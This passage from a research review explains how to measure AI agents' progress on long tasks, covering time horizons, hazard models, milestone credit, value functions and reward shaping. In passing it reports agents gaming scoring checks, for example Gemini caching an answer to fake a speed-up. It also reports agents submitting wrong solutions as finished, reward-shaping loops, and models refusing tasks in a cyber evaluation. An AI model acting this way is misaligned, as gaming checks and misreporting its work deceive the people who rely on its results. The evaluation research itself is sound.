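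| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budgets for software tasks are already large, which is the only reason the gains on them look small. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the 10-million-token limit. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems.

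HealthBench is the exception, because all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens and giving them hundreds of times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. When a curve flattens like this, it is reasonable to treat the remaining runs as failures, at least for agents working in the same way.

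These curves count a run as successful once any of its submissions is correct, so they never fall. They therefore overstate an agent's success when its owner doesn't know the right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers, and the results didn't change.

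A token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. For the best current models, this 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, so tests with the small budget understated the newer models' ability by more. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

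AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that these horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover different periods, but someone planning safeguards for the next year would want to know which figure is more accurate.

### Task length as a survival time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates a time horizon. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success,

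P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the decline. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are. The agent itself usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

Success falls with task length much as survival falls with age. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation for this, a constant hazard. Suppose an agent has the same hazard λ of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured in human time, and must avoid one throughout the task. The survival formula for a steady hazard then gives exp(−λt) as its chance of completing a task of t minutes. Success is 50% at h = ln 2/λ, so

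P(success) = 0.5^(t/h).

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, compared with 15 minutes from METR's own curve. Its predicted 99% horizon is 51 seconds.

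With a constant hazard, an agent that has avoided a fatal mistake for two days is exactly as likely to make one in the next hour as an agent that has just started. Analysts describe hazards that may fall or rise over time with a Weibull curve,

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the timescale. The hazard falls if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1 and rises if κ is above 1.

Suppose the ten-day translation project had a 50% chance of success at the start, and two days have passed without a fatal mistake. The chance of success is now 57% if the hazard is constant, 65% if κ is 0.6 and 51% if κ is 2. To use any of these figures, the project's owner must know that no fatal mistake has happened yet, which is difficult if a design error on day one shows up only on day nine.

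### Why the hazard seems to decline

Later analyses supported a declining hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard declines as a task goes on.

Zhao argues that the curve cannot support this conclusion because it compares different tasks at different lengths, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. The invented example below has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length. The agent has a 5% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one.

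| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failure in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours | 90.3% | 25% | 57.6% | 20.5% |
| 4 hours | 81.5% | 6.3% | 43.9% | 10.7% |
| 8 hours | 66.3% | 0.4% | 33.4% | 5.5% |

The last column shows how much average success fell over the last hour, as a percentage of the success rate an hour earlier. It drops from 27.5% to 5.5%, although the hazard within every task is constant. The agent fails almost all the long hard tasks, so nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones, which have a failure rate of 5% an hour. An owner who read the column as the history of a single run would expect a hard task to get much safer after a few hours, but its failure rate would still be 50% an hour.

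Ord warned of this effect in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves a general version. Any curve of METR's form with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks that each have a rising one. With β = 0.8, for instance, a mildly falling, a constant and a steeply rising hazard can all produce the same curve, given the right mix of easy and hard tasks. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish between them.

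METR's tasks vary a lot in difficulty. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If each run had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice helps show how much tasks differ in difficulty. In the example, a single run of a one-hour task succeeds 72.5% of the time. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard, two runs would both succeed 0.725² = 52.6% of the time. With the mix of easy and hard tasks, both succeed (0.95² + 0.5²)/2 = 57.6% of the time.

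That is also the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task, and this is no coincidence. With a constant hazard, getting through the same hour twice is as hard as getting through two hours once. Zhao extends this to other hazards. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, then

P₂(t) = P₁(2^(1/k) × t),

where P₁ is the success rate for one run and P₂ the rate at which two runs of the same task both succeed. An analyst can find the task length at which P₁ has fallen to P₂(t). If that length is 2t, the hazard is constant. A length of 4t would mean k = 0.5, a falling hazard, and 1.41t would mean k = 2, a rising one.

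When Zhao applied the method to two public versions of METR's data, no analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the strongest models, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. In the main analysis, the 95% interval included only rising hazards for all five of these models in the older data and nine of ten in the newer data. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, this was true of three of the five and none of the ten. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If a server problem makes several runs fail together, the hazard can seem to rise when it doesn't.

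### Are the first steps of a long task any harder?

Even with repeated runs, we can read these estimates as the history of a single run only if we also assume that the early part of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. A ten-hour programming task may violate it because the agent has to deal with a larger program from the first minute.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 60% of 48-step tasks. It may get through the first 24 steps of a long task 90% of the time and the next 24 only 67% of the time, which would mean that its hazard, or risk of failure at each step, rises during the task. Or it may get through each half of a long task 77.5% of the time, because long tasks are harder from the start. Both explanations give a 60% completion rate, and Zhao proves that no statistical method can separate such explanations using final results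 alone. The evaluator has to record whether each run was still correct after step 24.

Zhao did this in four experiments with a task that models must do step by step. Starting from a given number, the model multiplies by the first number in one list and adds the first number in another, then repeats this with the next pair. Each experiment used 100 new problems. The model attempted each problem eight times at one length and eight times at twice that length. The shorter version was the first half of the longer one.

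| Experiment | Model | Steps | Fall in accuracy on the shared first steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 |
| Replication, original settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 |
| Test of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption failed in all four experiments, even though the calculations in the shared steps were identical.

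The longer lists in the instructions caused most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens. Asking the model to report more steps while keeping the lists the same length had only a small effect. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the fall, and asking for more steps also made a clear difference.

Zhao also used the step-by-step records to measure the hazard within runs of a single length, which doesn't require the prefix assumption. With a constant hazard, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing 24. In the pilot, success at step 48 was about 50 percentage points lower than that, so the hazard did rise on this task. For gpt-oss-20b, success at step 96 was 13 points lower than it would be with a constant hazard.

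These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, and an agent that can test and repair its work may behave differently. Still, when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to its level on short tasks. The *EdgeBench* agents that restarted every two hours did worse than those that worked continuously, but they had to start from nothing each time. An owner who has checked an intermediate result could instead start a new run from it.

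### A claim that agents get worse as they work

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026), Mittal reports that the hazard rises during a run. The study covered nine models and 10,664 runs on artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain of links. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

That fall does not show that the hazard rises. The figures seem to include steps taken after an agent's first mistake, and Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from one, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. For example, if an agent has a 10% chance of a first mistake at each of 15 steps and never recovers, its average accuracy is 74% over the first five steps and 26% over the last five. To measure the hazard, Mittal would need to calculate, at each step, what share of the runs with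 no mistakes so far make their first one. A rise in that share would be strong evidence of a rising hazard, because mixing easy and hard tasks pushes it down over later steps.

Mittal's projections show signs of the same mixing. At the study's average reliability of 61% per step, an agent would complete eight steps 2% of the time (0.61⁸) and almost never complete 100. Yet the study projects 42% success for eight steps and 24% for 100. Such a slow decline could come from averaging separate projections for reliable and unreliable combinations of model and task, in which case hardly any combination would have a reliability near 61%.

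The study's task with hidden links gives better evidence of acceleration. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time when it had to follow four links, but only 20% of the time with eight. Each figure appears to come from about 15 runs. Even if the true success rate for four links were as low as 82%, a constant hazard would give 67% for eight. Either the hazard rises, or the first four links are harder to follow when the task has eight. A record of how many runs got past the fourth link in the longer task would help decide between the two.

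Mittal also found that shortening the agent's history made its decline steeper, and concluded that the number of steps matters more than the length of the text. Mittal and Zhao changed different things, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Zhao's result on longer lists. Zhao lengthened the material the model had to search, while Mittal removed parts of the agent's own earlier work, which it may have needed.

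### A limit on how long success should take

An owner may also want to know how long a run should take. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) gives a method for setting an upper limit on the number of interactions an agent will need, such as model calls or cycles of editing and testing. With a 90% target, about nine in ten tasks should finish within their limits. The method has to estimate these limits partly from censored runs. If the limit for a task was 60 interactions and somebody stopped the run after 20, nobody knows whether the agent would have finished within the limit.

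The method, called PROBE, handles tasks one after another:

1. Before a run starts, a model trained on earlier runs predicts how long the task will take and sets a limit, for example 60 interactions.
2. A random draw decides whether to observe the run up to that limit. A company could do this by continuing some of its stopped runs in an isolated copy of the software.
3. If an observed run is still unfinished at the limit, it counts as a miss. When the chance of observation was 25%, each miss counts four times, to stand in for misses among the runs that nobody observed.
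4. After a miss, the method makes later limits longer. After an observed success within the limit, it makes them shorter.

Suppose the company observes 25 of 100 tasks and three of them miss their limits. Each miss counts as four, so the estimated miss rate is 12%, and the limits need to be a little longer to reach the target of 10%.

When owners stop the runs that look worst, the stopped runs are not typical, but continuing a random sample of them to the limit shows how often they would have finished in time. However, a few heavily weighted misses make the estimate unstable. PROBE reduces this instability by using the predicted chance of a miss for each unobserved task. It then subtracts a matching amount from the observed tasks, so a poor prediction doesn't bias the average. It also chooses each task's chance of observation to get the most information from a fixed budget.

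Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software engineering, document search and instruction following. Limits taken directly from the prediction model were too short, and a simpler correction for censoring made them longer than necessary. PROBE came close to the 90% target with shorter limits than that correction. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. With 1,000 tasks and a 25% chance of observation, the allowance for random variation alone can lower the guaranteed rate by about 15 percentage points.

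The guarantee is also an average over all tasks, so limits could be too short for most hard tasks and too long for easy ones. If more than 10% of the tasks are ones the agent can never solve, no finite limit can reach the 90% target. The software experiment avoided this problem by predicting how long each recorded run lasted, whether or not it succeeded. PROBE also sets the limit before the run begins, so it doesn't use anything the agent does during the run. If an agent passes its limit, its owner knows that the run is unusually slow, which may be enough to justify a review.

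### Time horizons in November 2026

In METR's latest results, the best public models have a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a program can check. Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

METR needed harder tasks because its older ones had become too easy to measure the best models. It had expanded the older collection to 228 tasks in January (METR, 2026), but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. When METR used this collection to estimate a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

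The human times are also uncertain, partly because of censoring. A person who gives up on a task after six hours would have needed more than six, but METR averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

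Equal ratios of human time may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

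To judge a particular project, the owner needs the whole curve as well as the horizon. All three curves below have a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 8% |
| METR's form, β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 21% |
| METR's form, β = 0.8 | 4.8 hours | 5 minutes | 26% |

If the translation project would take a person 100 hours, its chance of failure at the start is 92%, 79% or 74%, depending on the curve. An owner who gives up on a project only when its chance of failure is above 80% would abandon this one under the first curve and let it run under the other two.

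## Partial credit for unfinished tasks

If no agent has finished a task, a score that counts only finished runs is zero for every agent, whether it got stuck at the first step or the last. Evaluators can learn more by giving partial credit. They may define milestones, which are intermediate states that count as progress, such as a program that compiles. Or they may write a rubric, a list of criteria that the work can meet in any order. Either way, they have to decide what to list, who or what checks each item, and how to combine the results into a score.

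The table shows a possible list for the ten-day translation project, assuming that the work would take an expert 100 hours.

| Milestone | Checked by | Points | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files translated | A script that counts them | 10 | 40 |
| The program compiles | The compiler | 10 | 10 |
| All tests pass | The test suite | 40 | 25 |
| The program runs as fast as the original | A timing script | 20 | 15 |
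| Another developer can follow the code | A reviewer with a rubric | 20 | 10 |

On day six, the agent has passed the first two milestones, which account for 40% of the milestones, 20% of the points and 50% of the work in expert hours. These are all correct measures of progress, but none of them is the chance that the project will succeed.

A program can check the first four items, but the last needs judgement. Grading answers in HealthBench, the set of medical questions mentioned earlier, also takes judgement. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and McFadyen and colleagues had a language model grade the answers against it.

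Some benchmarks give partial credit on a continuous scale instead. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks in AI research and engineering. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor solution to start from and a better one by an expert. An automated grader scored the agent's result from 0 to 1 relative to these two. If the poor solution takes 100 seconds to run and the expert's takes 20, a solution that takes 60 seconds would get 0.5 on a linear scale.

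### From milestones to a chance of success

Suppose a run has passed eight of ten milestones and has a 30% chance of passing each of the last two. Its score is 80%, but its chance of finishing is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. A run that has passed only five, with a 95% chance at each of the other five, scores 50% but has a 77% chance of finishing. An owner who used the scores to decide which run to stop would stop the one more likely to finish.

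For a task with k milestones that an agent must pass in order, the chance of finishing from the start is

P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | M₁, …, Mₖ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of passing a milestone given that the agent has passed all the earlier ones. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this formula in 2024 to estimate how likely agents were to complete dangerous tasks that they had never completed in full. The evaluator prepares the state that an agent would be in after each milestone, starts the agent there several times and counts how often it passes the next one.

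Estimating each milestone's success rate separately and multiplying them takes far fewer runs than repeating the whole task. If a task has two milestones, each with a 5% chance of success, the whole task has a 0.25% chance, and 100 complete runs would probably all fail. Trying each milestone 100 times takes about as much work as those 100 runs if each milestone is half the work, and it reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of almost ten.

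Researchers tested the formula in 2024 on ten short tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and compared the results with the formula's estimates. They first counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. Then they counted every run with the right final answer as successful. The table shows five of the tasks.

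| Task | Formula's estimate | Success with every milestone in order | Success by final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate the volume of a gas | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% |

With the strict count, the success rate fell within the formula's margin of error on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it was above that margin on seven, mainly because agents often reached the right answer in a way the milestones didn't allow for. Underestimating success is a serious fault in a safety test, where an evaluator would rather overestimate the danger.

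The prepared states can also cause errors. In the first task in the table, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven had produced poor code. The researchers started the second milestone from that code, and the agents did badly. The resulting estimate was 0.1%, against a true rate of 1%. Starting from a solution written by a person instead raised the estimate to 4.3%.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes another way the product can be too low. Suppose an agent chooses a good plan in half of its runs and passes both milestones, and chooses a bad plan in the other half and passes neither. An evaluator who starts the agent afresh at each milestone will measure a 50% pass rate at both and multiply the two to estimate 25%, but the agent finishes half of its runs. Only runs with a good plan reach the second milestone,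 so the agent's chance of passing it after passing the first is 100%.

If the agent never passes a milestone, that milestone's factor in the formula is zero. In that case, Phuong and colleagues let an expert pick the first useful action from several the agent suggested, and lowered the estimate according to how much this helped. Even when the agent's first suggestion was good, the estimate fell by half. On a task that required eight very easy steps, agents succeeded 96% of the time, but this method gave an estimate of 0.4% (0.5⁸).

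### When every attempt fails

An agent may be able to pass a milestone that it has never passed before. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 programming tasks in all eight runs. An agent that solves a task one time in ten would still fail it in all eight runs 43% of the time (0.9⁸). When two modified versions of the agent made another 664 attempts at those 83 tasks, ten attempts succeeded. The researchers did not attribute these successes to the modifications, because the original agent could have produced as many with more attempts.

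How much a record of failures should reassure us depends on what happens to the agent when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four milestones and an agent that has failed ten times at each. If its chance of success were 8.8% at every milestone, it would fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time, so we cannot rule out a chance that high at 97.5% confidence.

Now suppose the agent can keep trying, and each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. With the same test record, its chance of finishing depends on whether a failure erases its progress. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The chance that any given four consecutive attempts all succeed is 0.088⁴, or 0.006%, so even with 169 attempts its chance of finishing is at most 1%. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance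 of finishing exceeds 1% after 11 attempts.

The more favourable conditions hold when the agent saves its work or a person restarts it from the last good version. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone and is never more likely to pass one in real use than in the test. The ten short tasks show that the first of these assumptions is often false.

### A 32-step network exercise

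The Last Ones, the simulated network attack mentioned earlier, has 32 steps, and an agent's score is the share it completes. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. None of the models finished, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given all seven a zero and shown no progress over those 18 months.

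The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole exercise, or 43%. The expert would therefore spend an average of 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes on each of the last ten, so the step count made the agent look closer to finishing than it was.

AISI later estimated that the whole exercise takes 20 hours. That run covered 30% of the work if the extra six hours all belong to the last ten steps, and 60% if they all belong to the first 22. Weighting steps by how long they take a human is sensible, but the weights are uncertain.

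Agents finished the exercise soon afterwards. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

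The February figure of 22 steps was the best result from any single run, whereas the April figure of 22 was an average. That average included three complete runs, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps. A typical attempt by the April model therefore either completed the task or fell some way short of the February record. Anyone deciding how dangerous a model is should ask for the results of each run as well as the average.

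When steps must be done in order, an early obstacle can also hide how well an agent would do on later ones. AISI's second exercise, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part involving ordinary computers, so its failure showed little about its ability with industrial equipment. The newer version finished the exercise in three of ten attempts.

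Even a complete run is a surrogate for success against a real target. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized for triggering security alerts.

### Progress that disappears

A count of milestones can go down as well as up. An agent that has passed 90 tests may change a shared function and break 30 of them. An evaluator will then report 90 if they record the best state so far, or 60 if they record the current state. If nobody saved the earlier version, only the lower figure describes something the owner can use.

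To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues asked agents to save a version after each round of changes, so that a program could score every version. On average, most models' final versions kept between 93% and 99% of their best score, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kept only 80%. Its best versions were better than those of two other models, so an owner who saved them would have got more from it than its final scores reflect.

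The researchers also had a stronger model rewrite the instructions and automatic reminders given to agents. The new version told them to save every improvement that the scoring program had confirmed, undo failed experiments and restore the best version before finishing. It also told them to try a larger change when progress stalled. On the three tasks used to develop these instructions, the average score rose by 0.12. It rose by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, with no clear gain on different kinds.

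Two models can also reach almost the same final score in very different ways. The table compares GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Average over all tasks | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Share of the best score reached in the first version | 45% | 84% |
| Share of the remaining room for improvement used later | 47% | 17% |
| Versions scored per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
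| How often a new version was clearly worse | 13% | 7% |

Gemini scored far higher than GPT-5.5 on the first version, but GPT-5.5 made many more versions and finished level despite more setbacks. An owner who stopped runs with a low first score would lose many good GPT-5.5 runs and few good Gemini runs. Gemini's low setback rate doesn't show that it is more careful, because an agent that makes two or three versions has few chances to make one worse.

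### Who checks the milestones

Partial credit is only as reliable as the check behind it. The weakest check is to accept the agent's own report. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the agent submitted a solution in 93% of the runs that failed the tests, and only 0.4% of those runs ran out of time. If half of all runs failed and every successful run also ended with a submission, about 48% of submissions would be wrong (46.5 out of 96.5), and a "solution submitted" milestone would barely help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. A grader that reads the agent's summary without running the program has much the same problem.

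An automatic check can fail too if the agent learns how it works. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, agents wrote down lessons from one task and used them on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had noted a trick for satisfying the scoring program. On a task to speed up a standard calculation, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed part. Its best score rose by 0.62, although the calculation was no faster.

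Checks can also understate an agent's ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites research showing that in many evaluations, errors in using the provided tools account for more than half of failed tasks. It also describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which AISI underestimated models because some refused to continue or stopped trying. A missed milestone may therefore mean that the agent lacked the ability, that its tools didn't work or that it declined to do the task. Someone has to read the run's records to find out which.

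A list of milestones may penalise good work. Evaluators often write milestones by watching how a person does the task. A milestone for every tenth file translated by hand would give no credit to an agent that builds a tool first, like the one described earlier. Unrelated bugs can be fixed in any order, so a list that requires a particular order will miss some successful runs. Milestones work best when a later step is impossible without an earlier one.

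### Scoring the present state

A list of milestones looks back at what the agent has done. A value function looks ahead. It gives the expected outcome from the present state s,

V(s) = E[Y | s],

if the agent continues in its usual way. When Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V(s) is the chance of success that the owner has been trying to estimate all along. For the run with eight of ten milestones, V is 0.09.

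Two unfinished runs with identical files can have different values, because the agent's memory also affects how well it continues. Li and colleagues gave half-finished solutions either to the agent that had written them or to a fresh copy of the same model, with the notes and code comments removed. For six of the seven models, the next version was better on average when the agent kept its memory, with gains ranging from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. In a few cases the memory did harm, because the agent held on to a wrong conclusion.

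An action is good if it raises the value. Researchers call the change in value the action's advantage. An action that raises a run's chance of success from 40% to 55% has an advantage of 15 percentage points. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to post a comment on a web page but must log in first. Leaving the page for the login form makes success more likely, even though it looks like a step away from the goal.

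In practice nobody knows the value function, so researchers train a model to estimate it. An outcome reward model judges a complete run, while a process reward model scores each step. In mathematics, the score can simply be whether the step is correct. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes an influential experiment by Lightman and colleagues, in which training a reward model on every step of a solution gave significantly better results than training it on final answers alone. But the researchers needed 800,000 human judgements of individual steps.

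Steps in an agent's work are harder to label, since a wrong click may do no harm if the agent goes straight back. A common method is to restart the agent several times from each step and see whether it succeeds. Some researchers label a step as good if any of 16 attempts succeeds. This greatly overrates weak states, since one with only a 5% chance of success would be labeled good 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

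The agent time this method needs is also a problem for long tasks. If a ten-day run has 1,000 steps, and each step needs 16 restarts that take five days on average, labelling the run would take 16 × 1,000 × 5 = 80,000 agent-days. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls the method unreliable even on simple tasks and infeasible on complex, long ones.

Xi and colleagues avoid the restarts by training a model to predict the value after every step of an ordinary run. Training moves each prediction towards the later predictions and the final result. If the model predicts 40% after step five and 55% after step six, training raises the step-five prediction slightly. They also train the model to predict the change between steps, so that it captures progress as well as the chance of success.

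The researchers tested the reward model by using it to guide agents during tasks. At each step, the agent suggested several actions, and the reward model kept the most promising. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a small language model trained on its own successful runs succeeded 48% of the time without this help. With the widest search, it reached 76% using the new reward model, compared with 57% using an outcome reward model and 54.5% using a process model that predicted only the chance of success.

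More search made some results worse. With an even smaller language model and the outcome reward model, success on WebShop fell from 19.5% to 8% as the number of options grew. Xi and colleagues suggest that a wider search may find more actions that the reward model scores too highly. Each task had a limit of 6 to 20 rounds of interaction, so the results do not show that a model could estimate the value of a ten-day run.

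### Paying for progress in training

When an agent is trained with rewards (reinforcement learning), a reward that comes only at the end of a long run gives it little information about which of its hundreds of actions helped. Bonuses for progress could speed up learning, but they may also teach the agent to collect bonuses without finishing the task.

The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate this with a cyclist who loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the trainer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so riding forward and back again earns 1 point each time. With no limit on the number of moves, the cyclist earns more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. This happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded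 a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. The trainer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and pays the change in it. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

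where γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 1 and each move towards the goal raises the potential by 3, a move forward earns a bonus of 3 and a move back loses 3. Riding forward and back then costs 2 points overall, the same as without bonuses.

This works because the bonuses cancel out along the way, so their total is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, whatever route the agent takes. From any state, the bonuses lower the long-term value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse strategy optimal, unless the trainer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by working out all the changes to a reward that preserve the best strategies.

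Milestones can serve as a potential. Suppose a trainer gives one point whenever a failing test starts to pass. The agent can then earn points forever by repeatedly breaking and repairing a test. If the trainer instead uses the number of passing tests as the potential, the agent loses a point when it breaks a test and gets it back when it repairs the test.

The potential must also reach the same final value however a run ends. Otherwise the agent can score higher by leaving work unfinished. Suppose a finished program earns 10 points, and each of its ten modules adds 1 to the potential. A cautious strategy always completes exactly nine modules. A bolder one finishes the program 30% of the time and otherwise completes only two modules. If the agent keeps its credit for the modules, the cautious strategy earns 9 points and the bolder one averages 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4. If the potential returns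 to zero at the end, the cautious strategy earns nothing and the bolder one averages 3, the same as without any module credit.

The best potential would be the value function, since it measures how much each step helped. A poor potential does not change which strategy is best, but it can slow learning by steering the agent in unhelpful directions at first. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the best strategy.

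Bonuses that lack this guarantee can still work well. *AttnSR* (2026) divides a bonus or penalty among a run's earlier steps after the run ends. It decides which steps mattered by using the model's attention, a record of which earlier text the model drew on as it worked. Runs that did better than the recent average get a bonus, and the others get a penalty. If 90% of recent runs succeeded, the bonus is at most 0.025 and the penalty at most 0.225, compared with a reward of 1 for success. The agent can't earn more by adding steps, because the limit applies to the whole run.

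On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this raised success from 91.2% to 97.1%, cutting failures from 24 to 8 out of 274 (p = 0.002). Giving larger bonuses to later steps without attention reached only 92.3%. Gains on two other benchmarks were small or mixed, and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers also tried adapted versions of other methods on ALFWorld. One solved only one task fewer than *AttnSR*, while a version of the process reward model by Xi and colleagues reached 92%, hardly better than training on outcomes alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

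### Feedback before and after the consequences

Many AI models learn from people's ratings of their answers. People usually give these ratings right after the conversation, before acting on the advice, so the ratings depend on a forecast of how things will turn out, and the model can influence that forecast. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this feedback, which it calls foresight, with hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing the consequences.

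The researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of facts about three products, but the shopper had to ask for them. If the shopper needed a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it, the honest answer was that none was suitable. Another language model played the shopper and rated the conversations. One chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation. The other was trained on ratings given after the simulated shopper had made a decision and learned something about how it turned out.

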